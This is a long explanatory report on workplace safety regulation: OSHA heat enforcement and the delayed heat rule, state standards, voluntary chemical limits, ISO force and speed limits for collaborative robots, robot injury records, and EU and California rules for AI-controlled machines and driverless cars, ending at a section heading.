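OSHA made about 200 heat inspections a year between 2015 and 2020. In April 2022 it started a national emphasis programme, which sends inspectors to high-risk industries on days with a National Weather Service heat warning or advisory. By late December 2024 it had carried out about 7,000 heat inspections, according to OSHA's *Extension of CPL 03-00-024, National Emphasis Program* (2025). These led to 60 general duty citations for heat and 1,392 hazard alert letters, which recommend precautions but carry no penalty.

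60 citations ÷ 7,000 inspections = 0.9%

Many of the other employers may have done nothing wrong. But 147 of the inspections concerned deaths, and since there were 60 citations in total, at least 87 of those inspections had produced no general duty citation for heat. A few of these cases may still have been open, and OSHA can sometimes cite narrower rules instead, such as the duty to provide drinking water.

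The difficulty of proof probably explains part of this low rate. Under the 2022 programme, OSHA classed general duty citations for heat as "novel cases" that its national office had to review, as the law firm Fisher Phillips points out. OSHA now instructs inspectors to issue a citation when they have established every element of a violation, and allows them to send a letter when they have not. It also warns them not to describe the hazard solely as the employer's failure to take particular precautions, whereas under a specific heat rule that failure would itself be the violation.

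In April 2026 OSHA renewed the programme until April 2031. It dropped its goal of doubling heat inspections and cut its list of target industries from 79 to 55, removing 46 and adding 22, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *OSHA Refines Heat Enforcement Strategy While Federal Heat Rule Remains Pending*.

Reports conflict on what has happened to inspections since then. SEJ's *Trump OSHA Is Undoing Plans to Boost Workplace Heat Protections* (2026), summarising an August New York Times article, reports that OSHA is curtailing them. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Heat Stress Standard and the Employer's Decision Dilemma* (2026), published in October, says OSHA is inspecting for heat more actively than ever. OSHA's own average of about 2,400 inspections a year covers only 2022 to 2025, so it doesn't show which report is right.

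### The wait for a federal heat rule

NIOSH recommended a heat standard in 1972, the year after OSHA opened. OSHA published its first notice on such a standard on 27 October 2021, according to OSHA's *Previous Actions*.

| Step | Date | Years since the NIOSH recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| NIOSH recommends a heat standard | 1972 | 0 |
| California issues an outdoor heat rule | 2005 | 33 |
| OSHA publishes its first notice | October 2021 | 49 |
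| OSHA proposes a rule | August 2024 | 52 |
| OSHA's target date for final action | October 2027 | 55 |

If OSHA keeps to its timetable, the rulemaking will take six years, less than the agency's average of seven years and nine months. Nearly nine-tenths of the wait came before the rulemaking started. Latency partly explains the delay for asbestos, but it cannot explain this one.

The proposal bases employers' duties on the heat index and sets no maximum for heat. Employers would have to provide water, shade and rest at 80°F, and take further measures at 90°F, including a paid 15-minute break every two hours. The Labor Department estimated that the rule would protect about 36 million workers, Common Dreams reports.

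OSHA held hearings from 16 June to 2 July 2025 and accepted comments from participants until 30 October. Its July 2026 agenda planned a supplemental proposal for December 2026 and a "final action" for October 2027, according to *Regulatory Agenda Previews OSHA Actions on Emergency Response, Substance-Specific Standards* (2026), a news item from AIHA, the industrial hygienists' professional association. An agency can issue a supplemental proposal when it has substantially changed the original or when a lot of time has passed, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda*. A substantial change seems likely here, since SEJ reports that the administration is rewriting the rule. Workers might therefore get a federal rule in 2027 that requires much less than the 2024 proposal.

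Some members of Congress want to prevent any such rule. A House bill, H.R. 6213, would forbid the Labor Department to finalise or enforce the 2024 proposal "or any substantially similar standard", in the words of the House Committee on Education and the Workforce's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 6213* (2026). The committee approved the bill 18 to 15 along party lines on 21 July 2026, according to Safety+Health's *House committee moves to block OSHA from moving forward*. Nine senators had introduced a companion bill in April, the U.S. Senate's *Heat Workforce Standards Act of 2026* (2026).

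The committee's chairman, Walberg, called OSHA's proposal overly burdensome and "one-size-fits-all". The second complaint has some merit, because the heat index is a crude measure. On 26 July 2026 Las Vegas reached 111°F and Orlando 97°F, and Occupational Health & Safety notes that the heat index indicated the same level of alarm in both. NIOSH bases its recommended limits on wet bulb globe temperature, which also accounts for sun and wind and can rank the two cities differently. But OSHA's proposal already lets employers use that measure instead of the heat index.

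As of mid-October, the committee vote was the latest reported action on the House bill. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *The Future of OSHA and NIOSH in 2027* (2026), so a similar bill is unlikely to pass soon. However, a Democratic Congress could not easily force OSHA to finish a strong rule, because the president could veto any bill requiring one.

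The remaining delay will probably cost lives. An average of 48 workers a year died from environmental heat between 2021 and 2024, according to official statistics that OSHA thinks are too low. At that rate, about 150 would die between the 2024 proposal and the target date for final action:

48 deaths a year × 3.2 years ≈ 150 deaths

A rule in force throughout that period would have prevented only some of them, because others would have happened despite it and some states already have rules.

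### What state rules leave out

California issued its outdoor heat rule as an emergency measure in 2005, after several farmworkers died that summer, and made it permanent the following year. Workers there have had specific protection about two decades longer than most Americans. By April 2026, Colorado, Maryland, Minnesota, Nevada, Oregon and Washington also had heat standards. Virginia's regulators must adopt one by May 2028.

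These rules do not all cover the same people. Colorado's is part of its farm labour regulations, and Minnesota's applies only indoors. Washington's covers outdoor work, and the state began developing an indoor rule only in August 2026. It plans to release a preliminary draft before further meetings in 2027, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Washington Schedules Public Meetings on Possible Indoor Heat Rule for Workers* (2026).

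Most states have not set their own heat standards, although Representative Mark Messmer, who sponsored the House bill, argues that their power to do so makes a federal rule redundant. Garza points out that Texas and Florida have also barred their cities and counties from setting such standards. Workers there depend largely on the general duty clause. That clause offers little protection to many farmworkers, because Congress has long barred OSHA from enforcing its rules on farms with ten or fewer employees, unless the farm has recently had a temporary labour camp.

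### How far voluntary limits reduce exposure

Some employers follow limits that nobody enforces. In a University of Pittsburgh study, *Protecting Workers from Adverse Chemical Exposure*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2012) tested how much ACGIH's voluntary limits, the TLVs, affect what workers breathe. They used about 19,500 test results for 75 chemicals, taken from samplers that workers wore during OSHA inspections at 1,103 chemical plants between 1984 and 2009.

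The TLV matched OSHA's legal limit for some of these chemicals and was much stricter for others, and ACGIH changed some TLVs during the period. If plants follow TLVs, exposure as a share of the legal limit should be lower where the TLV is stricter. Inspectors choose which chemicals to sample, which could distort the comparison, so the researchers also modelled that choice. Accounting for it made almost no difference to the main result.

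Take a chemical with a legal limit of 100 ppm and a TLV of 50 ppm. Compared with a chemical whose TLV is also 100 ppm, the study's estimates imply that exposure would be lower by:

Average: 0.054 × 50 = 2.7 ppm

95th percentile: 0.42 × 50 = 21 ppm

The average effect is small partly because half the results were already below 1 per cent of the legal limit. The second figure, for the most heavily exposed workers, matters more for health, but it is still less than half of the 50 ppm reduction recommended under the TLV.

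A second version of the analysis casts some doubt on whether plants respond to the exact value of the TLV. In that version, exposure was 28 to 29 per cent lower where the TLV was stricter than the legal limit, whether the gap was large or small. Plants may just take more care with chemicals they know are suspected of causing harm.

When OSHA lowered a legal limit, average exposure fell by about as much as the limit did, roughly ten times the response to a TLV. But OSHA tightened its limits for only eight of the chemicals, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran caution that managers may have known these to be especially dangerous. The estimate also cannot hold for a typical chemical, because the average reading was only 38 per cent of the legal limit. If OSHA halved the limit, exposure would have to fall by 50 per cent of the old limit, which is more than the whole reading. The study is good evidence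 that binding limits do more than voluntary ones, but the true ratio is probably smaller than ten to one.

At least one result was above the TLV at 24.8 per cent of the plants overall and at 23.4 per cent for 2003 to 2009 alone. In those later years, 18.1 per cent of plants had a result between the voluntary TLV and the legal limit, which an inspector could not cite as a breach of the legal limit. OSHA tends to inspect plants where it expects high exposure, so the shares across the whole industry were probably lower.

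### Insurance and lawsuits

Employers also have a financial reason to prevent illness, because they must insure against workers' compensation claims. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain that this incentive works best for large firms, which either pay claims themselves or pay premiums based on their own record. A small firm's premium depends mainly on the claims of similar businesses, so it may hardly rise when one of the firm's workers falls ill.

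In many states, workers who can claim compensation cannot sue their employer. A few states allow suits over intentional harm or gross negligence, but both are hard to prove. A worker can cite exposure above the TLV as evidence of negligence, and an employer can use exposure below it as a defence, so a TLV that is too high can protect a company in court.

Workers can often sue the manufacturer of a dangerous product instead, as asbestos workers have done since a 1973 appeals court ruling. That gives manufacturers a reason to press customers to be careful, and some have refused to sell to companies known to break the rules. But a manufacturer can often avoid liability by giving an adequate warning, or by arguing that its customer already knew how to use the product safely.

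Compensation and lawsuits work better for heat stroke than for slow diseases, because with heat stroke the illness, the employer and the cause are usually clear at once. Bruce Revers, the California machinist with beryllium disease, was diagnosed 14 years after he stopped working around the metal. A claim that late could not have reduced his exposure, and would have given his employer little reason to protect his colleagues while he worked there.

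## Which dangers of robots can be given a numerical limit

An exposure limit for benzene works because inspectors can measure benzene in the air and researchers have linked its concentration to the risk of disease. No single measurement does the same for a machine that moves and makes decisions. Contact force comes closest, since engineers can calculate how hard a moving robot will press on a body and researchers can test how much force hurts. Other dangers, such as a bad decision in an unfamiliar room, are much harder to express as a number.

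### Force limits for each part of the body

In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. One of its operating modes allows a robot to touch a worker if the force and pressure stay below limits set for each region of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that a revised robot standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, adopted these limits unchanged. The revision also stopped treating any robot as "collaborative" in itself, because the safety of a robot arm depends on what it holds and where it works.

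The force limits cover blunt contact, and the pressure limits cover contact with smaller, more angular parts. The corner of a gripper causes pain at a lower force than a flat panel does because it concentrates the force on a smaller area. The specification does not allow sharp contact at all.

ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes sustained contact, which can trap part of the body, from a brief blow after which the body can recoil. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the sustained limit for the chest as 140 newtons (N), roughly the weight of a 14 kg object. The limit for a brief blow is at least twice as high, so at least 280 N for the chest. Like a chemical ceiling, these limits apply to every contact rather than to an average over the day.

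### The pain studies behind the limits

The limits are meant to stop contact at the onset of pain, but only some of them came from experiments designed for that purpose. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022), the pressure limits for clamping came from tests on 100 people at the University of Mainz. The limits for blunt contact and for impacts were estimated from older literature, and the specification treats these estimates as preliminary. *From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019) describes a search of more than 800 sources that found only a few usable studies of impacts.

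Behrens and colleagues therefore ran their own tests on 112 volunteers. To test clamping, an operator turned a hand crank that slowly pressed a rod against the volunteer's body until the volunteer released it with a switch. To test impacts, the researchers swung a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg at the volunteer, usually raising its speed by 0.05 metres per second (m/s) at a time, until the volunteer reported slight pain. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles before the blow. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, note that doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there could affect nerves that control vital functions.

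*Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021) gives the resulting limits for impacts. The limit at the breastbone is 110 N, well under half the 280 N that robots may now apply. The 110 N limit is the 75th percentile of the forces at which volunteers reported pain, so about three-quarters of people would still feel slight pain at or below that force.

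A limit set at the onset of pain may still permit minor injuries. In a pilot study of arms and hands, Behrens and Elkmann found that it took more force to cause pain than to cause a bruise or swelling. The largest group had only 14 people, so the evidence is weak. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page by the German accident insurers who funded much of this work, says that standards committees have the new results and will take them into account in the next revision.

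### From a force to a speed

A robot's controller can control speed, but it cannot predict the force of a collision. To relate the two, engineers treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents the soft tissue, and its stiffness *k* is the force needed to compress it by a given distance.

Suppose a robot of effective mass *m*<sub>R</sub> moves at speed *v* towards a stationary body part of effective mass *m*<sub>H</sub>. The tissue compresses until both are moving at the same speed, and at that moment the force peaks. Because momentum is conserved, the shared speed is *m*<sub>R</sub>*v* ÷ (*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>). Subtracting the energy of the two masses at that speed from the robot's original energy leaves ½μ*v*², where μ is the reduced mass:

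μ = (*m*<sub>R</sub> × *m*<sub>H</sub>) ÷ (*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>)

The compressed tissue now holds that energy. A spring under a force *F* stores *F*² ÷ 2*k*, so setting the two amounts equal gives the highest permitted speed:

½μ*v*² = *F*² ÷ 2*k*, and therefore *v* = *F* ÷ √(μ*k*)

Zanella and colleagues point out that it makes no difference whether the robot then bounces off, because the tissue has already experienced the greatest force.

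For the chest, the specification gives a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre (25,000 N per metre) and an effective mass of 40 kg. It estimates a robot's effective mass as half its moving parts plus whatever it carries. An arm with 30 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load therefore counts as 20 kg:

μ = (20 × 40) ÷ (20 + 40) = 13.33 kg

*v* = 280 ÷ √(13.33 × 25,000) ≈ 0.48 m/s

That is about a third of normal walking speed. A robot with an effective mass of 60 kg could move at no more than 0.36 m/s. For heavier machines, the permitted speed levels off at 0.28 m/s because the reduced mass cannot exceed the chest's mass of 40 kg.

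The next table repeats the calculation for other parts of the body. It compares twice the sustained limits that Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi list with the impact limits that Behrens and Zimmermann derived from the volunteers.

| Body region | Present limit, brief blow | Limit from volunteer tests | Permitted speed, 20 kg robot | Permitted speed, 60 kg robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 280 N | 110–120 N | 0.48 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
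| Abdomen | 220 N | 80 N | 0.60 m/s | 0.45 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 280 N | 250–410 N | 1.34 m/s | 1.33 m/s |
| Lower legs | 260 N | 270–280 N | 0.27 m/s | 0.18 m/s |

A robot can move much faster near a hand, which is light and gets pushed aside, than near a standing person's shin. The specification assigns the lower leg a mass of 75 kg because a standing person cannot easily pull it back. A robot that might touch several parts of the body has to stay within the lowest of their speed limits.

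Adopting the values from the volunteer tests would tighten some limits and loosen others. For the breastbone, the measured force and stiffness would cut the 20 kg robot's speed from 0.48 to about 0.19 m/s, while most of the limits for fingers would rise.

### What the speed limit leaves out

The formula assumes that the chest can recoil. If the worker is standing against a wall, the sustained limit of 140 N applies and the permitted speed halves to 0.24 m/s. Zanella and colleagues argue that the calculation should then also treat the body as immovable, which lowers the speed to 0.20 m/s.

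A heavy robot may also push the worker over. At its permitted speed of 0.36 m/s, the 60 kg robot carries 3.9 joules of energy, but the worker's chest has absorbed only 1.6 joules when the force peaks. The rest keeps the robot and the worker moving, and the limit does not cover injuries if the worker then falls.

Speed here means speed relative to the person, so the robot controls only part of it. If someone walks into a motionless 20 kg arm at 1.4 m/s, the collision exceeds the chest limit. The specification's estimate of effective mass is also rough. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which this estimate was often too cautious but missed a danger in some arm positions.

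Simpler limits have gaps too. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the final draft of the new standard included a reduced-speed mode that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. But under the force formula, the limit for a 60 kg robot touching a person's lower leg is 0.18 m/s.

Still, for blunt contact with an industrial arm, these numbers can be used much like an exposure limit. An employer can calculate the speed in advance, and an inspector can check the force with an instrument that mimics the body's stiffness. ISO's specification does not cover non-industrial robots, though it suggests its principles could be useful for them.

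### The record of deaths and injuries

The first known robot death in the United States was in 1979, when a robotic arm that retrieved parts struck a worker at a car plant. The arm kept running, and nobody found the worker for 30 minutes. In the NIOSH study *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read each account to confirm that a robot was involved. Layne found 41 deaths in 26 years, about 1.6 a year. That is a small fraction of the deaths from heat, though far more people work in hot conditions than near robots.

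Layne thinks the count of 41 deaths is probably too low, because the official injury codes had no separate category for robots and some accounts gave little detail. NIOSH had earlier announced 61 deaths for a shorter period, 1992 to 2015. Some of the difference may be because Layne required each account to confirm that a robot was involved.

Most of these deaths involved older kinds of robot. In 34 of the 41 cases the robot was stationary, and in 32 it hit the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 happened during maintenance, often when someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Layne mainly recommends guarding the robot's enclosure, and shutting off the power and locking it off before anyone enters. A contact limit would have done little to protect these workers, since robots behind guards normally run much faster than the limit allows.

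The best newer data cover injuries as well as deaths. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims from a state system that insures about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. Contact with objects or equipment accounted for 58 per cent of claims, overexertion for 21 per cent, and falls, slips and trips for 11 per cent. In 85 per cent of claims, the worker missed no more than a week of work. Six workers were permanently unable to work, and their claims made up about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

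Annual claims fell by 51 per cent over the twenty years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped, which is plausible. But the figures are counts rather than rates per robot or per worker, so changes in employment or in how people file claims could also have contributed. Still, the fall suggests that more robots need not mean more injuries.

Suresh and colleagues cite an analysis that found 77 severe injuries nationally in reports to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, which examined such reports, recommends sensors that can detect individual hands and feet, and measures to prevent finger amputations after contact. It also recommends more detailed accounts of each incident.

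### Robots that fall and robots that set the pace

Cutting the power to a fixed arm usually makes it safer, but a two-legged robot that has to balance may collapse. Take an invented humanoid that is 1.7 metres tall and falls like a rigid pole. Its head would reach the floor at:

√(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7 m/s

That is more than ten times the speed permitted for the 20 kg robot near a person's chest. A real robot would bend as it fell, so the figure is only a guide, but no plausible adjustment would bring a full fall within the contact limits. A regulator could instead measure how far the robot reaches when it falls and whether it can lower itself safely after an emergency stop. It could then set a minimum distance from people or a minimum time on backup power.

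The injury record contains almost no evidence on robots falling on people. Layne's data stop in 2017 and Ohio's in 2020, before companies had put many humanoids to work. Only 6 per cent of the Ohio claims involved mobile robots of any kind, and neither study has a category for these injuries.

Strain from working at a machine's pace has the opposite problem, with more evidence of harm but no simple threshold. A regulator could measure how many movements a worker makes per minute, the force each one takes and the time allowed for rest. But the same pace might be harmless for one task and damaging for another that involves twisting or reaching, so a single limit would be too strict for many jobs or too lax for some. Congress cancelled OSHA's ergonomics rule, which was the agency's attempt to regulate such injuries in general.

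The 222 overexertion claims in Ohio show that people strain themselves around robots. These claims cost about $10,000 each on average, nearly twice as much as contact injuries. But the category includes lifting robot parts and pushing equipment as well as repetitive loading, so it does not show how many workers were hurt because the robot set the pace. Robots can also take over the work that causes strain. Suresh and colleagues cite German research that linked robots to a 4 per cent decline in the physical intensity of jobs and a 5 per cent decline in disability.

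### Errors of judgement and software updates

A robot can stay within every force limit and still injure someone, for example by handing them a pan of boiling oil. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it fails to predict that the glass will slide off. The paper also describes the "reality gap", in which a model trained in simulation behaves differently in the physical world. The danger grows when the workplace differs from anything in the training data.

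The natural number for this danger is an error rate, such as serious mistakes per million tasks. Proving a low rate takes a great deal of testing. If a robot completes *n* independent tasks without a serious mistake, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that it is below one in a million, they would need:

3 ÷ 0.000001 = 3 million tasks without a serious mistake

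A hundred robots, each doing one task a minute day and night, would take three weeks to complete the test. That may be feasible for a company with a large fleet, but the result would apply only to places and tasks like those in the test. It would be little help in predicting how the robots would behave in a warehouse with different lighting or around a visitor in a wheelchair, and testers cannot list every unfamiliar setting in advance.

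Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after workplaces introduced AI-controlled robots. This is a reason for concern but weak evidence that the AI made bad decisions, because a new robot may also bring faster work or more contact with people. To separate these causes, investigators would need to know what the robot detected and why it acted as it did.

A software update can make a robot's test results out of date, because the robot may behave differently even though its body has not changed. Benzene's toxicity, by contrast, stays the same from year to year. A regulator could require the manufacturer to repeat a fixed set of tests after each update and compare speeds, forces, stopping distances and errors with the earlier results. A speed limit would remain reliable if a separate safety controller enforced it and the update could not alter that controller.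 An error rate cannot be enforced this way, so a major update could require repeating all 3 million tasks.

Perlo and colleagues argue that existing methods of testing robots are poorly suited to machines that keep learning. Neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues could sort their injury cases by software version. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* says that injury data systems lack details of how robot incidents happened, so a fault introduced by an update could go unnoticed in that data.

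### Harm that appears at once and harm that appears slowly

Most of the known injuries from robots are sudden. Open wounds, bruises and superficial injuries made up 48 per cent of the diagnoses in the Ohio claims. Conditions that usually develop gradually, such as carpal tunnel syndrome, disc disorders and damaged tendons, made up about 5 per cent. Sprains, which can be sudden or gradual, made up 22 per cent. Gradual conditions are probably undercounted, because the researchers found cases by searching short accounts of each injury for words such as "robot". Someone whose wrist wears out after years of loading a machine may not mention the machine.

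A sudden injury can still have a cause that takes a long time to establish.

| Danger | When the injury appears | When the cause is likely to become clear |
|---|---|---|
| Blow or crushing | At once | Usually at once |
| Balancing robot falls | At once | Usually at once |
| Machine-set pace | Over months or years, sometimes as a sudden strain | Late, because other work and ageing cause similar conditions |
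| Error of judgement | Usually at once | After someone examines the robot's records |
| Change after an update | Usually at once | After someone compares incidents before and after the update |

The manufacturer is likely to hold the best evidence of the last two. A worker can see that a robot dropped a load, but not whether it misread the scene or whether other robots with the same software have made the same mistake. A regulator could therefore have proof of an injury within minutes but wait years for evidence of a pattern, unless someone requires companies to share their records.

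## Rules that already cover robots and the dates of new ones

A regulator's power to demand a company's records depends on what kind of machine the company runs and where. Companies with driverless cars on California's roads must report crashes, and the state can restrict the cars within days. A robot in an American warehouse is subject only to OSHA's general rules on machinery. The European Union has set requirements for AI that could endanger people, but they do not have to apply to machinery until August 2028.

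### General machine rules in the United States

There are "no specific OSHA standards for the robotics industry", according to OSHA's *Robotics* page. In September 1987, eight years after the first known robot death in the United States, OSHA (1987) sent its regional offices safety guidelines to pass on to employers. A chapter of the OSHA Technical Manual now covers industrial robots, including those that work beside people. Neither document creates a legal duty, so 47 years after that death there is still no binding federal rule written for robots.

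Employers do have binding duties under more general rules. One requires them to have a machine's power shut off and locked off before anyone services it, a procedure known as lockout. Another requires guards on dangerous machinery. These rules address many of the deaths in Layne's study, most of which happened during maintenance. For older robots, then, poor compliance may have mattered more than the lack of a robot-specific rule.

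The guarding rule specifies the required result and lets the employer choose the design. The trade magazine Control Design explained in 2016 that a device must provide the protection, which must not depend on workers' skill or attention. An inspector can therefore cite a company for an unfenced robot arm without a robot-specific rule.

The rule is harder to apply to a robot designed to work without a fence. Its sensors and its limits on speed and force protect people, but OSHA has set no numbers for these. Lockout does not help someone who walks past the robot while it is working normally. An inspector could use the general duty clause, but would have to prove the danger case by case.

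OSHA's robotics page lists private standards that do contain numbers, with a warning that they are "NOT OSHA regulations". The page lists nothing on AI. A company therefore has the same duties under OSHA's rules whether it installs a robot controlled by a trained model or one that repeats a fixed programme. States that run their own safety programmes can set stricter rules.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

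The main private standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. ISO published one edition in 2011 and the next in 2025, after a revision that took nearly eight years. OSHA takes about as long to issue a rule on average, although ISO does not have to prove significant risk or defend its text in court. One standard is weak evidence, but it suggests that OSHA might not issue a robot rule sooner if Congress relaxed the legal tests. Experts from many countries and companies still have to agree on the technical content.

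In the United States the new edition is voluntary. OSHA's early power to adopt such standards without a hearing has expired, so it would need a full rulemaking to make this one binding. Until then, an inspector can use the standard as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard. OSHA's advice can also fall behind the private standards it relies on. Its robotics page still lists the 2012 American version, which is based on ISO's 2011 text.

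Under EU law, a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the European Commission has listed in the Official Journal, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer may prove compliance in some other way, but following the standard is usually easier.

ISO is also writing ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that must actively balance to stay upright. It was a committee draft in mid-2026, so experts were still settling the text. ISO's national members must vote on a later draft, and that vote alone lasts twelve weeks, so publication before 2027 is unlikely. Publication would not make the standard binding anywhere. An American employer could ignore it unless OSHA or a state adopted it, and a European manufacturer would gain the presumption of compliance only after the Commission listed it.

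China published a standard system for humanoid robots in 2026. A standard system is a plan of the standards an industry needs and how they fit together, so it places no duties on manufacturers by itself. China's national standards are either mandatory or recommended. Companies may not make, sell or import products that fail a mandatory standard. A recommended standard generally binds a company only if a law or contract requires it or the company has declared that it follows it. The government can make a standard for humanoids mandatory to protect health and safety, but the plan alone doesn't show when it will do so.

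### Why the EU postponed its AI requirements

The EU regulates robots mainly as products, so most duties fall on the manufacturer before a machine goes on sale. The current law is a 2006 directive on machinery. The Machinery Regulation, which the EU adopted in June 2023, will replace it on 20 January 2027. An annex to the regulation sets out the health and safety requirements for machines.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. AI in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component or is itself the machine, and if product law also requires an outside body to assess the product. Software that detects a person and stops a robot arm is a safety component, but software that only plans the arm's movements to save electricity is one only if its failure would endanger someone. Few programs that steer a heavy robot among people would fall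 outside the definition, because their failure could injure someone, but they would still not be high-risk if the manufacturer were allowed to do the assessment.

All of the AI Act's duties were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the duties for high-risk AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have started.

| Date | What happens |
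|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation 2026/1744 takes effect |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties begin for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as certain biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties begin for high-risk AI in several other regulated products, and equivalent requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

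The European Union said the delay was mainly because the technical standards and official guidance that companies needed were not ready on time, and neither were the national authorities meant to supervise them. Legislators no longer thought the original date was justified because keeping it would have raised costs so much.

The argument is reasonable, because a manufacturer told to make its AI suitably accurate needs to know how to measure accuracy and how much is enough. But slow work by private standards bodies can then delay a law that elected legislators have already passed. In the United States, a consensus standard usually becomes binding only if a regulator adopts it, whereas in the EU the requirement was already law and the lack of standards helped to postpone it.

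### How the two European laws divide machinery

For AI in machinery, the amendment also limits the AI Act to determining which systems are high-risk. The requirements for those systems will go into the Machinery Regulation, whereas originally a manufacturer would have had to satisfy both laws. According to EUROGIP's explainer, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should in principle need one assessment instead of two.

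The European Commission has to write the new requirements in delegated acts, which it adopts under powers given to it by legislators. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block such an act by objecting within two months, or four if they extend the period. The requirements must offer protection consistent with the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, training data and human oversight. They must also reflect the Act's duties to keep logs, monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. Those duties would give European regulators some of the records they need to investigate a robot's wrong decision or a faulty update.

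Moving the duties makes their start date less certain. Before the amendment, they would have applied to machinery automatically on a date fixed in the AI Act. They now depend on the Commission adopting another legal act by August 2028. If the Commission is late, manufacturers will have no specific AI requirements to follow. The amendment reduces the risk that late standards will cause delay, because manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act until there are equivalents for machinery.

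Even if the Commission acts on time, the Machinery Regulation will apply for about 18 months without these requirements. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) noted in July that the change brings no immediate new obligations for all machinery. Robots will still have to meet the regulation's general safety requirements during those 18 months.

Exempting older models could extend the wait. Under the AI Act, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The Commission will have to decide whether robots get a similar exemption. If they do, a humanoid first sold in July 2028 could stay on sale for years under the old rules, and regulators would have to decide which software updates count as a significant change.

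### Permits for driverless cars

Driverless cars are also embodied AI, but the rules for them are much stricter. In California, a manufacturer needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test cars on public roads and another to deploy them commercially. The manufacturer therefore has to satisfy the DMV before the public is exposed, whereas OSHA has to prove a significant risk before it can limit a hazard already present in workplaces.

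California's current rules for autonomous vehicles date from 28 April 2026. They require a company to test with a safety driver, and then without one, before it applies for deployment, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each stage of testing must cover at least 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 miles for heavy trucks.

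The mileage alone proves little. If a car covered 50,000 miles without a crash, the department could be 95 per cent confident only that its crash rate was below about:

3 ÷ 50,000 = 1 crash per 16,700 miles

Many Americans drive about that far in a year or so, usually without crashing, so the department also asks for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires the safety case to address AI safety, cybersecurity and the reliability of the equipment, and allows the department to consult outside experts about it. The company must also define the roads and conditions the car can handle, and certify that the car cannot drive itself outside those limits.

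A permit also gives the state control after approval. The department normally must give 30 days' notice before suspending or restricting a permit, but it can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard". It can cut the size of the fleet, bar certain roads or hours, or require a human in the car. The company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, but the order remains in force in the meantime. To have a restriction lifted, the company must show that it has dealt with the problem.

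According to a California State Assembly analysis, the state took away Cruise's permits for commercial deployment and driverless testing, and 36 companies hold permits to test with a driver.

California also wrote these rules fairly quickly. The California DMV published its formal justification, the *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), in April 2025 and adopted the rules about a year later. OSHA takes about three times as long on average for the same stage. The comparison somewhat favors California, because the DMV was updating rules for an industry that already needed its permission to operate.

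### Crash reports and recalls

The federal government relies on reports and recalls rather than permits. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. The order also covers advanced driver-assistance systems, which can steer and control speed while a human supervises. In 2025 the agency extended the deadline for reporting the most urgent cases from one day to five calendar days after a company learns of a crash, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

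California requires companies to send it the same reports, and will still require them if the federal government cancels its order. A driverless car must also store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before any collision, and the data must be kept for three years, so investigators can check what the car detected. Neither OSHA's general machine rules nor the injury records that Layne and Suresh and colleagues studied provide anything comparable for a warehouse robot.

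Crash reports miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. California's 2026 rules fill part of this gap by requiring companies to report data on events such as hard braking and cars getting stuck. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the department within 72 hours.

A manufacturer that recalls vehicles must tell NHTSA about the safety defect and fix it. For a driverless car, the fix may be new software. A recall covers every affected vehicle in the country, but it comes after the vehicles are on the road, and it protects people only if the fix works.

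### From the first incident to the freeway ban

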